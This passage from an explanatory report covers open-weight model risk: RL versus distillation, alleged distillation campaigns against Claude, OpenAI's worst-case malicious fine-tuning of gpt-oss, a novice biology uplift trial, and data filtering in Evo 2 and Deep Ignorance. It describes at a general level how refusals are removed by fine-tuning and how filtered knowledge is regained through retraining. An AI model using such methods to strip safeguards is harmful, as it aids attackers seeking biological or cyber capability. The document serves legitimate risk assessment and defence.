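Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model had already acquired the ability from its pre-training data, and that fine-tuning "just activates it". In support of this, only 53.6% of the 1,000 example answers were correct by their own grader's count, so the model probably picked up a way of working more than any particular mathematics. The original paper offered this explanation only as a hypothesis, and the experiment doesn't settle it, though *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account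 of the work, presents it as a finding. The researchers let the original model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, which never matched s1's performance. But this method would miss a correct answer that the model gave only once in 64 attempts.

### The chance of one success in k tries

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The example of fifty attempts at a 5% success rate follows this formula. With a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

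By the same formula, a model with a true success rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of failing a hundred times in a row, which limits what a tester can conclude from failure.

Researchers use *pass@k* for the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Training can raise it for small *k* while lowering it for large *k*. In a hypothetical example, a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time before training. After training, it solves one 60% of the time and never solves the other. Its expected pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, but its expected pass@100 falls from about 87% to 50%.

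### Does the training reveal ability or create it?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern repeatedly in mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. The original models caught up with the trained ones after tens or hundreds of attempts and then pulled ahead. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The original models could also already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers, though rarely.

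When a model solves a hard problem after many attempts, a lucky guess is usually a poor explanation. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Of the 25 that the original model got right at least once, 24 had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning. In programming, a guess will almost never pass every test case.

Several groups dispute the conclusion. *RL Grokking Recipe* is the clearest counterexample, since its model went from never solving some puzzles to always solving them. Earlier work had also found that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) draws on that work and makes the same claim for training that follows a planned progression of problems. On this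 view, Yue and colleagues measured the limits of short, simple training runs. They partly allow for this by limiting their claim to current methods and calling for longer training and better exploration.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) questions whether the total number of problems solved is an adequate measure. Its experiments on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the kind R1 used, also follow individual problems through training. Some problems that the original model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but over time the model lost more and more of the problems it could once solve. A falling total can therefore hide new abilities. Restricting the training updates to the problems with the lowest success rate raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

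Two other papers are closer to the view of Yue and colleagues. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes training that improves single-attempt scores while erasing rare correct solutions, and concludes that new ability has to come from something extra, such as distillation, search, tools or a curriculum. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that the training changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. This is a narrow test, and it would not detect every way a model could gain abilities.

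Some of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple sub-tasks lets a model build long chains of reasoning that were absent before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem in about 0.1% of attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the problem in about 35% of attempts. The original model could already do each step some of the time, but someone who tried it on the whole problem a hundred times would probably have seen only failures.

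The dispute matters to people who test models before release. If training mostly reveals ability, testers can get a fair idea of what training will bring out by sampling the original model hundreds of times, without training anything. If training sometimes creates ability, testers also have to run the training. The results so far favour doing both, since even the critics of Yue and colleagues find that the original model can do far more than its first answer suggests.

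### Cheap checks and expensive ones

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Yue and colleagues could check attempts against test cases and answer keys, and they chose the measure to explore the limits of a model's ability, not its practical usefulness.

Software is often easy to check. Its author can usually run it on their own machine and find out within seconds whether it does what they wanted, and a failure has almost no consequences. Attempts on somebody else's system are different, since failures there may alert the defenders. In laboratory biology, the only real way to check a procedure may be to carry it out, which takes materials, equipment, skill and days or weeks of waiting. Even then, a failure may not show whether the instructions were wrong or the person made a mistake.

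At a success rate of 2%, one success takes 50 attempts on average. A programmer who can check each attempt in ten seconds would spend about eight minutes checking, while a person in a laboratory who needs two weeks per check would spend nearly two years. If training raises the success rate to 60%, the programmer saves a few minutes, and the person in the laboratory needs a little over three weeks on average.

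Training that "only" makes a model more reliable therefore matters, because reliability is most of what a user lacks when answers are slow or expensive to check. Fortunately, the R1 recipe is hardest to apply in these areas, since reinforcement learning also needs many checks. DeepSeek lists a reliable checker, hard questions and enough computation among the method's requirements, and treats tasks without such a checker as an open problem.

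Gains in one area can still spread to others. R1's training relied heavily on mathematics and code, and the model scored 12 points higher than V3 on GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, chemistry and physics. A developer can't assume that training on harmless, checkable problems will leave a model's scientific ability unchanged, although answering exam questions is very different from doing laboratory work.

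### Distillation from closed models

The smaller R1 models and s1 were trained on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. Someone sends the stronger model many questions, records its answers and if possible its reasoning, discards the poor ones and fine-tunes another model on the rest. This avoids the main limitation of reinforcement learning, which is that a model has to solve a problem before it can learn from it. Yue and colleagues found that distilled models, unlike those trained with reinforcement learning, could solve problems beyond the base model's range.

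The stronger model can be closed, as Gemini was for s1. A capability can then end up in an open-weight model even though the closed model's developer never released its weights and nobody stole them. The developer keeps some control, since a model that refuses dangerous questions provides no examples of how to answer them. But another model can still learn general skill at reasoning, programming or using tools from its harmless answers.

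Many companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model is contentious. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in 2025, after R1 came out, and repeated the charge in a letter to a US congressional committee on 12 February 2026. In the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI complained about efforts to "free-ride" on American laboratories. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of taking more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

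Anthropic's later allegations were larger. In June, it added operators linked to Alibaba to those it accused, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. A subsequent threat report covered at least seven Chinese laboratories, including Xiaomi and SenseTime. The February figures below come from The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), and the later ones from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

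| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in the later report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Not among those accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not among those accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

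Z.ai also co-wrote the framework for open-weight models by Tse and colleagues.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much capability was transferred. Muennighoff and colleagues got a large gain from 1,000 well-chosen examples, so even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have mattered. But some exchanges may not have been used as training data. According to Infobae, Anthropic also said that Alibaba had used Claude to build training infrastructure and that Moonshot had presented Claude's answers to its customers as coming from its Kimi models. Anthropic's one specific claim about training was that Alibaba had used Claude's reasoning to fine-tune three versions of Qwen.

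Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic based its February attributions on internet addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and reports from other companies. Anthropic also argued that the volume and focus of the requests were unlike normal use. This is reasonable evidence of who sent the requests, but the records are Anthropic's own, and they can't show how much the resulting models improved. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) points out, has consistently supported export restrictions on China.

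US agencies have since backed the accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI that also recommends countermeasures, names six companies and alleges that DeepSeek's campaigns helped to train both V3 and R1. DeepSeek had given a different account in *DeepSeek-R1*, where it wrote that V3-Base was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek denied deliberately including such material in the final phase of pre-training, but that denial does not cover the later stages of training.

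China has rejected the allegations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Critics say the American companies also face accusations of training on other people's work without permission. Distillation also happens in the other direction. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used several models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

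Anthropic's main safety argument is that models made by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, because fine-tuning on a model's helpful answers doesn't teach another model when to refuse. The distilling company can add its own safeguards, but if it publishes the weights, anyone with modest skill can remove those safeguards.

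## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It had trained them to refuse dangerous requests, but users could undo that training and then make the models better at something harmful. Before the release, OpenAI therefore removed the larger model's refusals and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate how capable an adversary could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this *malicious fine-tuning* in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

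### Testing the model an attacker could make

Developers of earlier open-weight models estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that a determined attacker will alter the model first. A refusal test gives no evidence about premise 3 of the inability argument, that the model stays below the dangerous level after people modify it. Developers can get some direct evidence about that premise by fine-tuning the model as an attacker would before deciding whether to publish it.

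The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They also assumed the attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss with the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its commercial reasoning models.

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser while working on questions relevant to biological threats. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find hidden text. OpenAI also tested a version changed only so that it no longer refused requests, which helped distinguish gains in ability from the effect of removing refusals.

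OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking) and its own closed model, o3. It had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is at the High level if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

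### What the fine-tuning achieved

The table combines results from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which tested a slightly different version of the model.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long written questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two, and one point above o3 in the paper |
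| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3 |
| Professional-level capture-the-flag challenges | Not measured | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Not measured | 0%, like every model tested |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with a browser.

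Most of the gain in biology came from the browser and from the model no longer refusing requests. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused a test and the fine-tuned one seldom found anything useful online. The fine-tuned model's failures there were mostly general, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. None of the several other techniques the researchers tried added more than four points.

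They also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. That many attempts may be feasible for someone searching public code on their own machine, but not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues found at most a marginal gain in biology over other open models, and wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The abstract of the later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* no longer mentions this decision and concludes only that the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

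### How far below "High"?

In absolute terms, OpenAI's case is that even the fine-tuned model was weaker than o3, which was below the High threshold. This is reassuring only if o3 was well below it. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, describes o3 as close to the threshold. o3 had beaten the expert score on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but the one on published laboratory procedures. In July 2025, OpenAI had already begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

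So OpenAI judged that gpt-oss was not High largely because the model was weak at laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI had aimed extra training at this weakness and the model still fell short, which is much better evidence than a low score from a model without that training. But there was no large safety margin in case somebody later found a better way to train it.

OpenAI assumed a strong attacker. It reports that the final training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $4.2 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. The attacker's budget was of the same order, and at least three times DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of turning its pre-trained model into R1. Few criminals have that much money and a team with the skill to use it.

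Even so, the researchers may have missed some of what the model could do. They list their small training sets and simple scaffolds as limitations. They also did no further pre-training, which might have restored hazardous knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. METR points out that OpenAI did not ask its reviewers to consider better-resourced organisations that might raise the model's dangerous abilities by accident. A biology start-up, for example, could retrain the model extensively for its own work and publish the result for anyone to download.

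Methods invented later are harder to account for. The test used the best techniques OpenAI had in mid-2025, and the weights will still be available when better techniques appear. Stronger models also make better teachers for distillation, although OpenAI saw no improvement when it fine-tuned gpt-oss on cybersecurity solutions from a forerunner of o3. An attacker with a new method will usually apply it to the best open model available, and gpt-oss soon stopped being that. This limits the damage from OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, but a developer whose model will lead the field for longer can't rely on the same protection.

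### A baseline that keeps rising

The other part of OpenAI's case concerns *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and tools. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models and mostly tested them without a browser, so their worst-case scores would presumably have been higher, making gpt-oss look less risky by comparison.

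However, models with equal scores may not be equally useful to an attacker. The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, while DeepSeek built R1 from a model with 671 billion. Publishing a model that is much cheaper to run and fine-tune can give more people the same ability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at scores and that ease of use could matter too.

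The baseline also changed during the test. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally stronger. Then two other companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and in follow-up tests OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology. Partly because of these releases, OpenAI could say that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. This is a reasonable account of what the release added, but it also means that the same model could fail a marginal-risk test one month and pass it the next, because the result depends on which other models are available.

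If every developer reasons this way, open models can reach a dangerous level without any single release appearing to matter. Suppose the dangerous level on some test is 60%, the best open model scores 40%, and each new release beats the last by 3 points. Every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but the seventh release scores 61%. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk. The problem has become more pressing since their study. The open model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks by 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

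The absolute threshold is supposed to stop this process, so it matters a great deal who sets it and whether outsiders can see it.

### Outside reviewers and OpenAI's replies

OpenAI designed the test, ran it, set the threshold and made the decision, but it asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked urgent. Among other changes, it added training relevant to laboratory troubleshooting, created the test on unpublished procedures and reported refusals separately from other failures.

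It turned down three urgent recommendations:

- One was to use a stronger scaffold, which picks the best of several attempts, in every test. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little more from it.
- Another was to drop the test on published procedures from its criteria, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because no other gave the same information.
- The third was to measure how much an open model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, so the result would say little about real malicious tasks.

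The last reply is fair but doesn't settle the reviewers' question, because an attacker might use a closed model for most of a project and need an open one only for the parts the closed model refuses.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and counts eight as implemented, one fewer than it says OpenAI claimed. Its main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High level, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI first replied that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model scored below o3, but the absolute argument is hard to check because they must rely on OpenAI to say where High begins.

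METR's review did not cover whether OpenAI should publish the weights, and METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the paper and the final version, though it says its conclusions did not change.

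In OpenAI's defence, few outsiders could have run this experiment, because they don't have its reinforcement-learning system. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the resources can repeat the test, but a bad result then comes too late to affect the decision to release them. Giving auditors full access before release would avoid this problem. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that such access allows more rigorous estimates of worst-case harm, especially for open-weight models.

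### Similar tests in 2026

Thinking Machines, another developer, has run a related test. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity tasks. It found no new help for attackers and results comparable to those of existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release.

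This test was narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the models to stop refusing, but not training them to get better at dangerous tasks. The simpler test is worth running because part of the gain OpenAI found in biology came from removing refusals, but it can't measure what an attacker would gain from further specialist training. Beyond test scores, Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, and it says that being less dangerous than the most dangerous open models is not sufficient grounds for release.

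In the public model card for Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model released in August 2026, Meta judged the risk partly by comparing the model with others. The card, which appears in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, mentions no adversarial fine-tuning. Meta found the model roughly in line with others of its size in chemistry and biology, and weaker than larger open models, and concluded that it was unlikely to enable new threats. Meta also ran its own tests on the obstacles that usually stop or limit real attackers, and these too indicated moderate or lower risk. For cybersecurity, it inferred the risk level from Muse Glimmer being broadly weaker than Muse Spark, the closed model from which Meta distilled it. This is an efficient way to assess a small model, but it doesn't measure how much each model would improve under an attacker's training.

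### Whether high scores mean real help

All these tests use scores as a proxy for whether the model helps someone cause harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined this more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

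The participants had eight weeks to work through five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

| Completed the core tasks | With AI models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
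| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The result was four people against five, which shows no benefit from the models but doesn't rule one out. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. The researchers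 did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

The participants' experience suggests why strong test scores had not led to success. The models often got genetic sequences and materials wrong, and a novice may not notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. Participants who used the models more did not do better in cell culture.

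One of the available models was o3, which OpenAI had used as the ceiling for gpt-oss. OpenAI also defines High in biology by how much a model helps novices, so the trial is closely relevant to its decision to release gpt-oss. If o3 and its rivals helped novices only modestly, a fine-tuned gpt-oss with similar or lower scores probably would not have helped them much more. The trial result supports the release better than the scores do, although OpenAI did not have that result at the time.

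The trial does not show that this holds for every attacker. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask better questions, and the trial did not cover cybersecurity. Its participants had four hours of instruction in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", a phrase they cite from Wallace and colleagues. They also expect better models, specialised biological tools and more experienced users to produce different results. They published in February 2026, six months after the last laboratory session, and all three companies had released stronger models by then.

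## Evo 2 and models trained without dangerous data

Some of gpt-oss's weakness in biology may have been deliberate, because OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of its training data. Evo 2's developers relied on this approach much more heavily for their model, which reads and writes DNA. They left out a whole category of viruses and published the model, its code and its training data for anyone to use.

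### What a genomic language model does

DNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides, written A, C, G and T. A *genomic language model* learns from DNA much as a text model learns from sentences. It predicts the next letter in a sequence, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to make the right letter more likely. Over trillions of letters, the model learns patterns that evolution has preserved, such as where genes begin and end, without anyone labelling them.

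The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, developed Evo 2 with the chip company Nvidia. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a larger version with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, and a smaller one with 7 billion parameters. Training took several months on more than 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), so few outsiders could repeat it.

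Researchers can judge a mutation by comparing the probabilities Evo 2 gives the original and mutated sequences. A mutation that makes the sequence much less likely is probably harmful, because evolution tends to eliminate harmful changes. Arc reports over 90% accuracy at telling harmless from potentially harmful variants of BRCA1, a gene associated with breast cancer. The model can also write DNA by predicting one letter after another. Brixi and colleagues used it to generate sequences resembling a small bacterial genome and a yeast chromosome, and used other software to compare them with natural DNA.

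### The missing viruses

Brixi and colleagues excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi) from Evo 2's training data, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. They wanted to publish the model without spreading the ability to manipulate or design human viruses. Outside experts had warned of possible misuse after the previous model, Evo 1, was released, and the team worked with them on the exclusions. The excluded category is much wider than human viruses, so the model is also less useful to scientists who study viral diseases in crops.

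The researchers then checked whether the exclusion had worked. One of their measures was *perplexity*, which indicates how uncertain a model is about the next letter. If the model gives the correct letters probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model's perplexity is 1 if it always gives the correct letter a probability of 1, and 4 if it gives all four letters equal probability. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which means it predicted them poorly.

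Two other tests gave similar results. The probabilities Evo 2 gave to mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins worked in laboratory experiments. When the team tried to get the model to produce proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random.

Arc's announcement says the scientists "ensured" that Evo 2 would not give productive answers about these pathogens. Brixi and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, warning that later training for a specific task might get around the exclusion. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training restored at least some of the model's ability to make predictions about human viruses, though this is far from showing that the model could design a working virus.

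Arc's tests were good evidence for premise 2 of the inability argument, that the released model was weak in this area, but they were not evidence for premise 3, that it would stay weak.

### Deep Ignorance

A text model learns facts from millions of documents, so removing one subject is harder than leaving out a category of genomes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data could do it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in their safeguards, so they could compare filtered models directly with an unfiltered one.

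The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for words on a list of terms associated with dangerous biology. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the main training data.
2. A small language model, trained on documents that experts had labelled, read the rest and removed those it judged hazardous.

Together the two stages added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search caught. In the final phase of training, when the data included more specialised material, the strict filter removed 9.4% of documents and the two-stage filter removed 5.0%, so the second stage kept nearly half the documents that the word search alone would have removed.

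O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous subjects. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that models could answer without knowing the subject. On a version where the model had to assess each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no net loss of ability outside biology.

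The filtered models also withstood much more retraining than earlier safeguards had. Developers usually try to suppress dangerous knowledge after the main training, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can generally undo this. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on biology text close to the removed subjects for 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens, and the models still substantially resisted regaining the knowledge. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring it back, although it quickly weakened the best of the older safeguards.

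This is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is about 0.06% of the models' original training data. The fine-tuning took around 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can manage a hundred steps can almost certainly manage thousands. They expect the real obstacle to be getting good training material. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and they cover only a fairly harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge.

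The Evo 2 findings measure something different from those of O'Brien and colleagues, though at first sight they look worse for filtering. Evo 2's improvement is measured against the released model, which was very weak on human viruses. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well their filtered models held out compared with an unfiltered model and with other safeguards. A filtered model could improve noticeably and still be well behind one trained on the missing data from the start.

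Filtering has a more basic limit: it can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a passage containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. *Circuit breaking*, a safeguard that disrupts how a model processes dangerous material internally, did prevent models from using the supplied information, and combining it with filtering worked better than using either alone. But no combination worked when the researchers both retrained a model and supplied the information.

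O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model may add little, since someone who can find the right passage can also read it without one. This is true of a single fact on a single page, but the argument is weaker when the model itself has to search for and combine information from many places, as gpt-oss did with a browser in OpenAI's worst-case test.

These models were also small, with modest abilities, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to give practical help. A leading model with a little relevant knowledge might work out some of what the filter had removed, but we can't tell how often from tests on a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

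### Why cybersecurity is harder to filter

When other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because filtering suits precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime.

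They did not test cybersecurity, but on this explanation it should be a poor candidate for data filtering. Much of the knowledge an attacker needs is ordinary programming knowledge. A programmer who wants to fix a security flaw has to understand why it is a flaw, so documents that explain this help programmers as well as attackers. Such explanations are common in manuals, bug reports, course notes and the code itself. A filter strict enough to remove them would produce a model that writes worse and less secure software.

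Even a perfect data filter might not help much against hacking, which depends heavily on general skill. Most of the fine-tuned gpt-oss's failures at hacking exercises came from general weaknesses that better training on harmless programming tasks could fix. A computer can check solutions to many of these exercises, so a developer can also use reinforcement learning to build hacking skill without collecting any documents about hacking.

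Developers of models with strong hacking abilities have therefore relied more on controlling who can use them. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it first to about 50 partners, who used it to find and fix flaws in software. Developers of hacking agents must also decide whether to withhold their code and methods.

### Graded access to biological data

If a filtered model's safety depends on how hard its missing data are to get, the obvious next step is to control access to those data. More than 100 researchers endorsed this idea at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists drew up early safety rules for genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues have since proposed a system of five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). Jassi Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard worked on both this proposal and Evo 2.

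| Level | What it covers, in general terms | Main condition for access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General data on viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on certain traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on dangerous traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
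| BDL-4 | Data on altered viruses that are more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance |

For the top two levels, researchers would work in a *trusted research environment*. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check could leave. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England. An AI model trained on the data can retain the dangerous ability after it leaves the environment, so Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data inside.

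They want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting them, and an institutional or regional committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The board would handle the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Anyone who disagreed with a ruling could appeal to an independent body.

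This design responds to complaints about existing American oversight. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for research and regulates it, and many of its rules bind only the institutions it funds. Its committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. The proposed rules would also apply to private companies. If Congress is slow to act, Bloomfield and colleagues would accept NIH rules as a temporary substitute.

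### Managed access to biological AI tools

Another proposal, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, is to control access to the models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four levels of risk. Anyone could download tools at the lowest level. For the others, users would have to show that they had a legitimate purpose, with stricter checks as the risk rises.

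Carter and Butchello would also set lighter checks for using a model through a hosted service than for obtaining its code and weights. Commercial developers already do something similar. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, through a hosted service, but gives the weights only to academic and other non-commercial users.

A developer can't share the code and training data freely and still control the model, since anyone with enough computing power could train a copy. It is also difficult to assign a risk level to a model like Evo 2. It might belong at the lowest level if judged by its performance on human viruses at release, but it could belong higher if the assessment allowed for later training.

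### Costs to research

Restrictions mostly affect people with good intentions. According to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, critics warn that limits on pathogen data could hold back science and international cooperation, and the World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that the most competitive AI systems use all the data available, so leaving out large amounts reduces performance.

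Secure environments are also expensive, especially those with enough computing power to train large models. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform, with user fees covering part of the cost, so that small laboratories can comply. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer cheap or free hosting for models whose developers follow the rules.

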